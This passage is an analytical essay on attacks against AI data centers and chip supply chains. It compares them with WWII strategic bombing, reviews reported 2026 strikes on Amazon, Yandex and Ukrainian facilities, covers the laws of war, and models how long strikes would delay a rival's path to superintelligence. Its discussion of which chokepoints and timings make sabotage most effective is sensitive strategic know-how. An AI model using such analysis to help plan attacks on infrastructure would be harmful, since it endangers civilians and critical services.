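This is encouraging for a defender, but the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters. The simulated failures were also scattered and temporary, whereas a bombed site may never come back. If the site held one of eight equal groups, the run could continue at about seven-eighths of its former speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a slightly larger test, in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four American regions. The links between them carried two to five gigabits a second, about a millionth of the capacity in Epoch AI's example. The model was as good as one trained at a single site.

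Large companies have started to train models across multiple sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has linked campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager calls the result "a network of sites supporting that one job". The network also lets Microsoft move different kinds of AI work between sites, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025), so it would make shifting work after an attack easier.

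These companies are spreading out mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI expects them to still prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since long links add points of failure and multiple sites make permitting harder. A future training method might also need faster communication than is possible between distant sites. Volunteers and small firms can pool their chips over the internet, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that they are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade to rival the leading developers.

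AI sites are also much harder to hide than Messerschmitt's forest factories. The sites in the 23-site example would average more than 400 megawatts each, and Epoch AI already tracks such construction using satellite images and public permits. Dispersal would therefore give an attacker more targets without concealing them. Having more targets helped Germany greatly in 1944, when each one took hundreds of bombers to attack, but it would help a defender less against an attacker with plenty of accurate missiles.

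### Burying data centers

Burying a data center would make it harder to destroy, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. Germany's underground factories were also slow and expensive to build.

Delay is especially damaging in an industry that grows this fast. Suppose that an ordinary site takes two years to build and a buried one takes six. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If that continued for the extra four years, the largest ordinary sites would have almost 30 times as much power capacity when the buried one opened as they had four years earlier. The trend will probably slow before then, but the buried site would still lag behind the largest ordinary ones. Its owner could fill it with newer chips, but could not easily add power and cooling.

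The case is stronger for protecting small facilities that a country cannot do without. Copies of important models take up almost no room, and a modest number of protected chips could keep the most essential services running. Cheaper measures, such as the blast walls that German bearing plants used, may also help ordinary sites. Even a buried data center would need its own power supply, as Daimler-Benz's underground engine factory did.

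### Dependence on steady power

A data center's need for power most resembles that of a synthetic oil plant, which could stop for lack of steam or electricity even with most of its equipment intact. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 96 sites it now covers could together draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

Backup generators offer some protection, but Converge Digest's *Microsoft Details Network Silicon and Data Center Architecture* reports that Microsoft designed one recent campus to rely on a dependable grid connection instead. The design aims to have power 99.99 percent of the time, or less than an hour without it each year. This is sensible in peacetime but would be a poor choice for a country that expected attacks on its grid.

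Short power cuts would do little harm to training, which can resume from the last saved copy of the model. They would do more harm to people who need answers from a model during the cut. A study cited by Epoch AI found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

Long outages are harder to work around, because a company cannot quickly get a grid connection at a new site. In the US, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. A company that lost a data center would therefore have a strong reason to rebuild it in the same place, where an attacker could strike it again, as the Allies did with Germany's oil plants. Some companies plan to generate their own power. The Modern War Institute essay mentions a proposed campus with its own nine-gigawatt gas power station, but the station would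 still need a steady supply of gas.

### A supply chain with few makers

In AI, the kind of concentration that the Allies saw at Schweinfurt exists mainly among suppliers. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it makes most of them in Taiwan. Its Arizona factory also produces advanced chips, but in early 2026 TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the US is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

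Like bearings, chips last for years, so data centers would keep running if the factories stopped, but compute would stop growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. A country that had expected to triple its compute in a year would end up with a third of what it had planned. The recovery times in the table above would no longer apply.

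Chip supply would also be much harder to restore than bearing supply, because a chip factory takes years to build and the best chips have no substitute as convenient as the plain bearing was for the ball bearing. AI companies have few spare chips, since they install them almost as soon as they get them.

If China lost a large part of its AI compute, it would have to rely on imports, smuggling or rented capacity for years, because its own chipmakers could not replace the loss quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would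 give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

A Chinese attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as America's. But American export controls already keep most of TSMC's best AI chips out of China, so Chinese AI developers would lose less than American ones. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that this gives China a reason to act before TSMC's American factories can work independently. Stratechery argues for selling China advanced chips, so that China would also suffer if the factories were destroyed.

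## What the 2026 attacks on data centers did

States attacked commercial data centers for the first time in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how much damage such attacks do and how the owners recover. Government data centers in Ukraine were attacked earlier, and were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to a Microsoft report cited in CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). CEOBS also cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026.

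### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and on March 1 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Soon afterwards a drone hit the ground near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged the site. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, notes that Iran may have been aiming at something else. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). People in the UAE could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's sites there were still not working normally on March 11.

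Amazon had planned for accidental failures but not for war. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies, far enough apart that an ordinary accident should disable only one. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of a long outage in any year, and the outages were unrelated, the chance of two or more zones failing in the same year would be about one in 3,400. But an attacker can hit several zones at once. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and Amazon said the damage exceeded what its design could withstand.

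On July 21 Iran attacked the Bahrain site again, this time with missiles. Iran said it attacked because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). CNN dates the first attack there to April 30, but Amazon's statements put it in March, so CNN may mean the second disruption.

On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The company said most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

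The attacks did little visible harm to Amazon as a whole. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion from April to June, a record pace, while Bahrain was offline. The company planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure.

### Army pay in Tehran

An attack in Tehran on March 11 hit a data center with ties to Bank Sepah. The site held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strike disrupted military pay and stopped the bank's online services at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker, but CNN reports that the United States attacked one Iranian data center, which may have been this one.

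Late pay, an administrative problem, was the clearest reported effect on armed forces from any of the 2026 attacks. Long delays may hurt morale, but they do not stop a missile unit from firing.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

By late September Russia was hitting commercial data centers in Kyiv. On September 25 it struck an office building housing a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day it hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the September strikes cut off internet access for about 100,000 households. The September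 25 attack also killed at least three people.

Backup sites help only if the attacker cannot destroy them too. On October 19 a Russian ballistic missile attack destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup data center, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts five strikes on Ukrainian data centers in October, based on Russian Defense Ministry reports, and repeats Moscow's claim that the sites supported Ukrainian forces.

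On October 14, Russia hit a data center of the bank Ukrsibbank along with several power plants, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026). The attack left at least 600,000 people without electricity, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of losing the data center.

### How Yandex recovered

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs search, email, maps, taxis, payments and cloud computing in Russia. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's six data centers. Those at Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and the one at Kaluga lost several modules, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Taxi drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings. The federal systems for veterinary oversight and pesticide tracking went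 into emergency mode, though the agency involved blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region.

Yandex restored its services much faster than it could replace its equipment. Search, maps, taxis and email were gradually coming back by October 11. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports that the key functions of every service were working again by October 29, three weeks after the first strike. But an industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of new equipment could take up to six months. Yandex presumably relied on its three undamaged sites and whatever equipment had survived. It also arranged for three rival cloud companies to quickly take over affected customers' work.

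On November 10 Yandex said that it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data but could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

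Yandex restored files on Yandex Disk, its online storage service, more completely. Users could access 99.55 percent of the data by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026), and 99.99 percent by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

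These percentages measure access to stored data, so Yandex could have recovered nearly every file and still been short of servers. In October, Russian market participants thought it would be nearly impossible to buy servers in large numbers before the end of the year. They expected prices to rise for everyone, partly because operators were also paying for protection against drones. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

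Yandex needed three weeks to restore its main services, while Amazon's Bahrain region was still offline after six months. The damage in Bahrain may have been worse, and Iran attacked again in July. But Amazon also had less reason to hurry. It could move its customers to other countries and had little to gain from rushing new equipment into a war zone, while Yandex serves mainly Russians and had to restore its services in Russia. In 1944 the Germans likewise kept restarting the Leuna oil plant while the Opel truck factory stayed shut, probably in part because they needed fuel more than trucks. The long outage in Bahrain is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a government could restore a data center it urgently needed.

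### Lost services and lost AI capability

Phillips O'Brien, the historian who stresses how much bombing disrupted German supplies, thinks the Yandex strikes show how future wars will be fought. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), he predicts that data centers will count as an "effective and legitimate strategic target" from now on, and that states will attack them even in conflicts short of war. In a possible early case, someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius on October 18. Some in Lithuania blamed Russia, though CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for the Starlink satellite network.

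O'Brien also argues that attacks on data centers can weaken an enemy's information warfare, which he considers far more important than tanks. The evidence for this is thin so far. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed the claim. O'Brien takes Moscow's efforts to play down the attacks as a sign that it was worried, but Moscow would probably have played them down in any case.

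Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the attacks will have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is not a serious competitor. A university aligned with the Kremlin has put Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. O'Brien and Martin could both be right, since O'Brien is writing about the effect on a country at war and Martin mainly about competition between the AI leaders.

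Martin did expect the strikes to set back Russia's own AI work. Yandex kept three supercomputers at the sites, all running on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia would find hard to replace. Other reports took a similar view, including ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were not yet back online at the time. Yandex had an obvious interest in saying the machines were unharmed, but if the statement is true, Russia lost some weeks of use and none of those chips.

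Even losing all three supercomputers would have been a small loss by world standards. Together they can perform 50.36 quadrillion operations a second in the high-precision arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings. Nvidia rates an A100 at up to 19.5 trillion, so they must contain at least 2,600 A100s, and perhaps 4,000, because real performance falls short of the rating. An H100 does roughly three times as much AI work as an A100, so the three supercomputers equal about 900 to 1,300 H100s, or around a thousandth of the capacity of the largest AI site in the world.

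The small size of these data centers also made their chips easy to move. At the usual eight chips to a server, 4,000 chips fill about 500 servers, which a company can load onto trucks and plug in at another site with a few megawatts to spare. A developer with a million chips could also move them, but would be unlikely to find another site with enough power and cooling.

A few days after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data center that the Russian bank Sberbank was still building. The unfinished site provided no services, so the attack could only reduce the bank's future capacity. That makes it the closest case so far to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though it was an act of open war and nobody has shown that it delayed an AI project.

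No public evidence shows that the strikes in the Gulf interrupted military use of AI. It is unclear whether the Amazon sites did any military work, according to The Intercept. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. When a service member uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the work usually goes to a separate, secure Amazon cloud, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). But sending data over long distances takes time, which gives militaries a reason to run AI close to the fighting. If armed forces used the Gulf sites, they were therefore more likely running AI there than storing data, according to Just Security.

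An attack on the secure sites could have more serious effects. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost data centers, particularly in wartime (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

### Insurance and new sites

The attacks may so far have affected plans for AI data centers more than existing AI compute. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a project whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. The original plan was for a ten-square-mile campus, but by September the UAE was reportedly reviewing the project.

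Threats probably contributed to this as well as damage, since a state can discourage investment without attacking anything. On March 11 an outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran might strike in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

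Insurance has become more expensive, and some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. An insurance executive told CNN that data centers are like giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if ordinary policies do not pay for acts of war. It also wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. That might deter some attacks, but it would commit the United States to respond to strikes on privately owned data centers abroad.

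Investors have not abandoned the region. CNN reported in August that the Gulf states were still committed to AI, though a political scientist it interviewed thought foreign companies might hesitate to build there. The Modern War Institute essay describes investment going to Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are also within range of Iranian missiles. According to the essay, the United States and China are likely to keep most of their data centers at home, where only a major attack could reach them.

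### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may target only military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" at the time. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs AI for targeting would normally meet both conditions. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the site is civilian.

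Iran's stated reasons for attacking Amazon do not meet this standard. Amazon's contracts with the US military do not make all its buildings targets, because the particular site has to serve the military or be about to. Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before attacking. This can be very difficult, because even cloud companies may not know what customers are doing on a given server.

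Many data centers do both military and civilian work. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside when judging whether the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them. If the military can quickly get the same data from a backup at another site, destroying one copy brings little advantage, which makes it harder to justify heavy civilian losses.

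Another dispute concerns objects that help a country keep fighting without taking part in the fighting, such as an export industry that pays for weapons. The United States accepts some of these "war-sustaining" objects as lawful targets, while many other governments and most legal scholars do not. Under the Pentagon's manual, an object's contribution to military action need not be "direct" or "proximate", but a study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Under the American view, a belligerent might argue that it can attack a data center because the enemy's economy depends on it. Under the narrower view, Yandex's taxi and payment services would not make its data centers lawful targets, though any work they did for Russian forces might. The Bank Sepah site is a harder case, because paying soldiers is more closely connected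 to the fighting than running taxis, but the connection is still indirect.

Anthropic trained Claude partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana, and the US military reportedly used Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that past training is not enough to make such a site a lawful target, but that it could become one if it is now training a model the military uses in operations. An attack is harder to justify legally if the military might only adopt the model in a few years, because the law requires more than a hypothetical advantage.

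These rules apply once states are at war. A state that bombed a rival's data center in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all under the United Nations Charter, which generally prohibits force except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization.

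## How long strikes would delay a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to stop a rival's AI project, but do not estimate for how long. A first estimate comes from a 2026 quantitative model of strikes on AI compute. Its author concludes that even extensive attacks would delay a determined country's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and could not prevent it indefinitely. In every scenario, an attack in the last year of development caused a delay of three years at most.

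### How the model works

The model compares the dates on which a country would reach a goal, such as the computing needed to train a superintelligent system, with and without an attack. The goal is measured in "effective compute", which counts better software as well as more chips. If a new method halves the calculations needed to train an equally good AI model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

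The goals are milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and, after that, superintelligence. The model's estimate of software progress, which speeds up when researchers have more compute, is also based on the group's work. Romeo Dean forecast the world's total compute, and the breakdown by country and site relies largely on Epoch AI's data.

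China's share is an exception because those data cover China thinly. The model puts it at about 14 percent of world compute, based on two estimates from the newsletter ChinaTalk. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China has obtained by every route, and a companion article by Nick Corvino estimates the total from what China's AI models need. The model uses a lower share of 9 percent for the date of an attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and rented capacity by then. If compute doubles every nine months, the gap between 14 and 9 percent equals about six months of growth, so an error here would shift China's timeline only modestly.

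### What the model predicts

Destroying data centers alone would do little to delay a rival's AI. A country that lost 90 percent of its compute would soon replace most of it with new chips if it kept to its construction plans.

The maximum delay from attacks on chip production is nearly ten times as long. At most about ten factories make and package the most advanced chips. The author thinks losing them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and lithography machines were undamaged. Attacking data centers and factories together does not lengthen the maximum delay much, but it keeps the attack effective until later in the race. The longest delays come from attacking both and then destroying 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month.

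These attacks would be very large. The author conservatively estimates several dozen targets, which may be too low. Even if all 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were American, destroying every one would eliminate only about 61 percent of US compute. The database may be missing some large sites, and compute may become more concentrated, but a 90 percent loss looks like an extreme case.

### Why a single strike washes out

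Chip production can now quickly replace the computing capacity of even the biggest sites. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

A formula shows how the loss shrinks over time. Suppose a country has compute *C*, which doubles every *g* months, and needs compute *L* to reach its goal. Without an attack it gets there after *g* × log₂(*L* ÷ *C*) months. An attack destroys a share *f* of its compute, but planned additions continue, so from then on the country is short by the fixed amount *fC*. It reaches *L* only when it would otherwise have had *L* + *fC*. The difference between the two dates is:

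delay = *g* × log₂(1 + *fC* ÷ *L*)

In October 2026 Epoch AI put the doubling time for new computing capacity at nine months. At that rate, a country that loses 90 percent of its compute needs 8.3 months to get back to its old level. But if its goal requires four times its pre-attack compute, the attack delays the goal by only 2.6 months. The country would have needed 18 months to reach that goal without the attack, and by then it is installing chips fast enough to replace everything it lost in less than three months.

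The doubling time matters less than the size of the goal. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time at seven months, which would cut the two delays to 6.5 months and two months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A similar calculation applies to attacks on chip factories. In the table below, an attack removes 90 percent of all later deliveries, and nobody rebuilds the factories.

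| Compute the goal requires | Time to reach it without an attack | Delay if 90% of data centers are lost | Delay if 90% of new chips are lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | Already reached | 8 months | None | 30 months |
| 2 times present level | 9 months | 5 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| 4 times | 18 months | 3 months | 27 months | 30 months |
| 16 times | 36 months | Under 1 month | 29 months | 30 months |

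The further away the goal is, the less the country is delayed by losing data centers and the more it is delayed by losing factories. The combined attack causes a 30-month delay in every row because it leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have at any later date, and tenfold growth takes 30 months. If the attacker also kept destroying nine-tenths of the new data centers, only a hundredth of the planned additions would survive, and the delay would roughly double to 60 months.

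These figures count only chips, but the country also loses the work those chips would have done. If the goal requires four times the present compute, the country gets its chips 2.6 months late and does much less computing in the meantime, so it takes about 4.2 extra months to complete the same total amount of computing since the attack. The effect of the attack therefore still fades, but somewhat more slowly for research that builds up over time.

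### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government could also recover much of the loss by reassigning the compute it still has. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, to the leading AI company. The company stops serving customers, who previously used 37 percent of its compute, and devotes all its compute to AI research and development.

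Suppose the leading company had 20 percent of the country's compute before an attack and used 63 percent of that for research, or 12.6 percent of the national total. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains, all for research, the company has 9 percent of the former total. Its research compute has fallen by only 29 percent.

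If the attack destroyed half the country's compute, the project would have 45 percent of the former total, more than three times what it had been using for research. The model's author calls weak strikes of this kind "involuntary industrial policy". For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving its leading AI company more compute than it would have had without the blockade.

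In practice, the transfer would be slower and less complete than in the model, which allows it to happen in the same month as the attack. Adapting software and linking separate sites would take longer, and other users, some of them military, would object.

A government could also make this transfer only once. The author expects governments to take control of AI projects because of the same fears that might lead a rival to attack. If a government had given the leading project nearly all its compute before the attack, little would be left to reassign, and a project that lost 90 percent of its chips would lose close to 90 percent of its research compute. Germany's aircraft industry had similar unused capacity in 1944, because its factories had not yet been working double shifts.

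### Money, materials and power

The delay fades only if data center construction keeps accelerating after the strikes. The author acknowledges that attacks would discourage private investors and insurers, but assumes the government would make up the difference.

The delay could be far longer if investment stopped growing. Suppose that after losing 90 percent of its compute, the country kept adding chips only at the present monthly rate. It would need about 51 months to reach four times its old level, a delay of almost three years instead of 2.6 months. Most of that delay would come from investors not increasing their spending, since adding chips at the present rate would delay the goal by 21 months even if the attack had destroyed nothing.

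In 2026, Amazon kept investing heavily after it lost its Gulf sites, but the UAE reportedly put Stargate UAE under review. A war that hit the main American sites would be a much harder test of whether investment would continue. The Asia Group, a consultancy, warns in *ai and data centers* that lasting doubts about AI investment would also hurt pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, because American technology shares are so central to world markets. A government might then have to rescue the financial system and rebuild its data centers at the same time.

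Strikes can disrupt chip supply without hitting a chip factory. Qatar supplied more than 30 percent of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, until Iranian strikes on its Ras Laffan gas fields shut down most of that production.

The strike model also leaves power supplies and staff undamaged. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a broader contest in which two countries each build up their own compute, power, water, data and workforce and try to degrade the other's. Some of the methods it describes don't use explosives, such as stirring up local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need. Its model is qualitative, so it provides no estimate of delay to compare with the strike model's.

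Losing power or suitable buildings could easily cause a longer delay than losing chips. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that racks of AI chips drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centers cannot provide without rebuilding. A country that replaced its chips might therefore have nowhere to run them. In these respects the strike model probably underestimates the delay, especially for attacks that damage the grid.

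### How much software progress can make up

Software progress would shorten the delays in the table considerably. Growing compute tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, or 30 months at nine months each. But at the rate CNAS cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. If that continued, effective compute would double about every 4.2 months, and the country would make up the loss in 14 months. The 60-month delay from continued attacks would fall to about 28 months, within the model's three-year limit for late attacks.

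That is the best case for the victim, because researchers with a tenth of their chips can run far fewer experiments. If software progress stopped until the country had rebuilt its compute, the delay would be longer than in the table. The strike model falls between these extremes. Compute has diminishing returns in research, so a project that loses half its chips loses less than half its progress, while one that has already lost 95 percent is slowed badly by further losses.

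The assumption matters most near the end of the race. The author argues that strikes cannot keep a rival from superintelligence indefinitely, because AI systems will by then be improving their own algorithms too quickly. But those systems run on the chips that an attack would destroy, so if automated research needs a lot of compute, an attack would slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to make up for the lost chips. Nobody has observed how automated research responds to a sudden loss of most of its chips, so the three-year limit is one of the model's less secure results.

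### Early strikes and late evidence

Attacks on chip factories work best early, when most of the chips a project will need do not yet exist. Suppose that an attack stops all new chips *T* months before a country would reach its goal. The country then has to do without *T* ÷ *g* doublings of compute and get them from better software instead. If software efficiency doubles every *h* months, and keeps doing so after the attack:

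delay = *T* × *h* ÷ *g*

With software efficiency doubling every eight months and compute every nine, stopping chip production delays a rival's AI by slightly less than the time the rival had left to reach its goal. Stopping production three years before the goal causes a delay of 32 months, while stopping it six months before causes a delay of about five. If AI-driven research doubled software efficiency every three months, stopping production a year before the goal would cause a delay of only four months.

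Late attacks would cause even less delay than these figures suggest, because many chips have left the factory but are not yet running. If the backlog were proportionally as large as it was at the end of 2025, data centers could keep growing on schedule for about three to seven months after chip production stopped.

Forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The AI Futures Project judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

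If these forecasts are right, attacking chip factories has lost much of its value. If superhuman AI were due in 2031, a country would still be waiting for more than four years' worth of chips, so an attack could delay it for as long as the factories took to rebuild. If the date is 2028, an attack can stop only one or two years of deliveries, and the formula gives a delay of about 11 to 21 months. If superhuman AI is a year away and software is improving quickly, the delay may be only a few months.

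The forecasts could also be wrong, in which case factories would matter for much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a country could join an agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw, because its factories could go on producing chips for many years. The paper proposes monitoring production, which it considers feasible because so few companies make AI chips and the equipment for them. This concentration also makes the industry vulnerable to attack, but monitoring would leave the factories intact.

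An early attack is hard to justify because, as the strike model's author points out, the evidence that the rival's project is dangerous is weakest when an attack would do the most damage. By the time powerful systems exist, the chips that matter are already installed. Public debate seems to be following this pattern. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former national security official wanted the United States to start preparing for possible strikes on Chinese data centers. Under the November forecasts, that was perhaps two years before superhuman AI.

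### Other estimates

Few other writers have put numbers on the delay. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead estimates the probability of each of three steps in the argument for MAIM, using an American project and a Chinese attacker as the example. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take actions that delayed the project by at least six months. He puts the chance that the United States would then back down, rather than risk a world war, at 60 percent. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

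A single strike on data centers would often fail to cause even a modest delay of six months. By the formula for chips alone, destroying 90 percent of a country's compute delays its goal by at least six months only if the goal requires no more than about one and a half times the compute the country had before the strike. Without the strike, a country that close to its goal would have reached it in less than six months.

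Delaney considers negotiation as well as destruction, and he expects the longest delays to come from both countries agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement could last much longer than repairs would take, but it would depend on each side being able to verify the other's compliance. He also thinks a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics and power grids across a wide area, could set AI back by years. That is roughly in line with the strike model's larger figures, but such an attack would harm a whole society, not just its AI industry. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Delaney mentored the strike model's author.

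Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would achieve even this much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage can prevent progress at all, and adds that states have no clear or observable point at which to act. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model, and so stay competitive without matching America's AI industry. Theft would be far less dangerous for China than bombing, although a stolen model would still need chips to run on.

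A delay is also worth less if the attack changes how the victim uses the time. The strike model's author expects a bombed country to move its leading project into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. An attacker hoping to give researchers time to make AI safe might leave them working under much worse conditions.

### How the pattern differs from wartime

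The model's results resemble what investigators found when they studied German industry in 1945. Schweinfurt and Hüls recovered from attacks that the Allies did not promptly repeat, while repeated attacks kept the oil plants from recovering. The German government also protected urgent production by taking resources from less important users, as the government in the model does with compute.

However, an industry growing this quickly would recover faster after each attack, whereas recoveries at Leuna tended to take longer as unfinished repairs accumulated. If an attacker left the chip factories alone and destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute every time it returned to its original level, the first recovery would take about eight months, the second five, the third under four and the fourth under three, because the country would be adding more chips each month. The attacker would have to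 return more and more often, and many of the targets would be new. These recovery times depend heavily on investors continuing to pay for new chips, and they would probably give up before the fourth attack.

The best time to attack is also earlier for chip factories than it was for German industry. The Allies' bombs did more harm per ton late in the campaign, when Germany had fewer reserves left to absorb the damage. An AI rival, however, installs more of the chips it needs every month. If an attacker waited until it could strike again quickly, as the Americans might have done at Schweinfurt, the rival might no longer need the factories.

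## Whether striking compute would weaken a rival's power to retaliate

Striking a rival's AI compute might delay its future systems by months or a few years. Whether it would also weaken the rival on the day of the attack depends on how its armed forces already use AI.

### Factory or fuel supply

Training a model resembles building fighters in that lost production affects the armed forces only later. If a state loses a training run, its forces can go on using last month's model.

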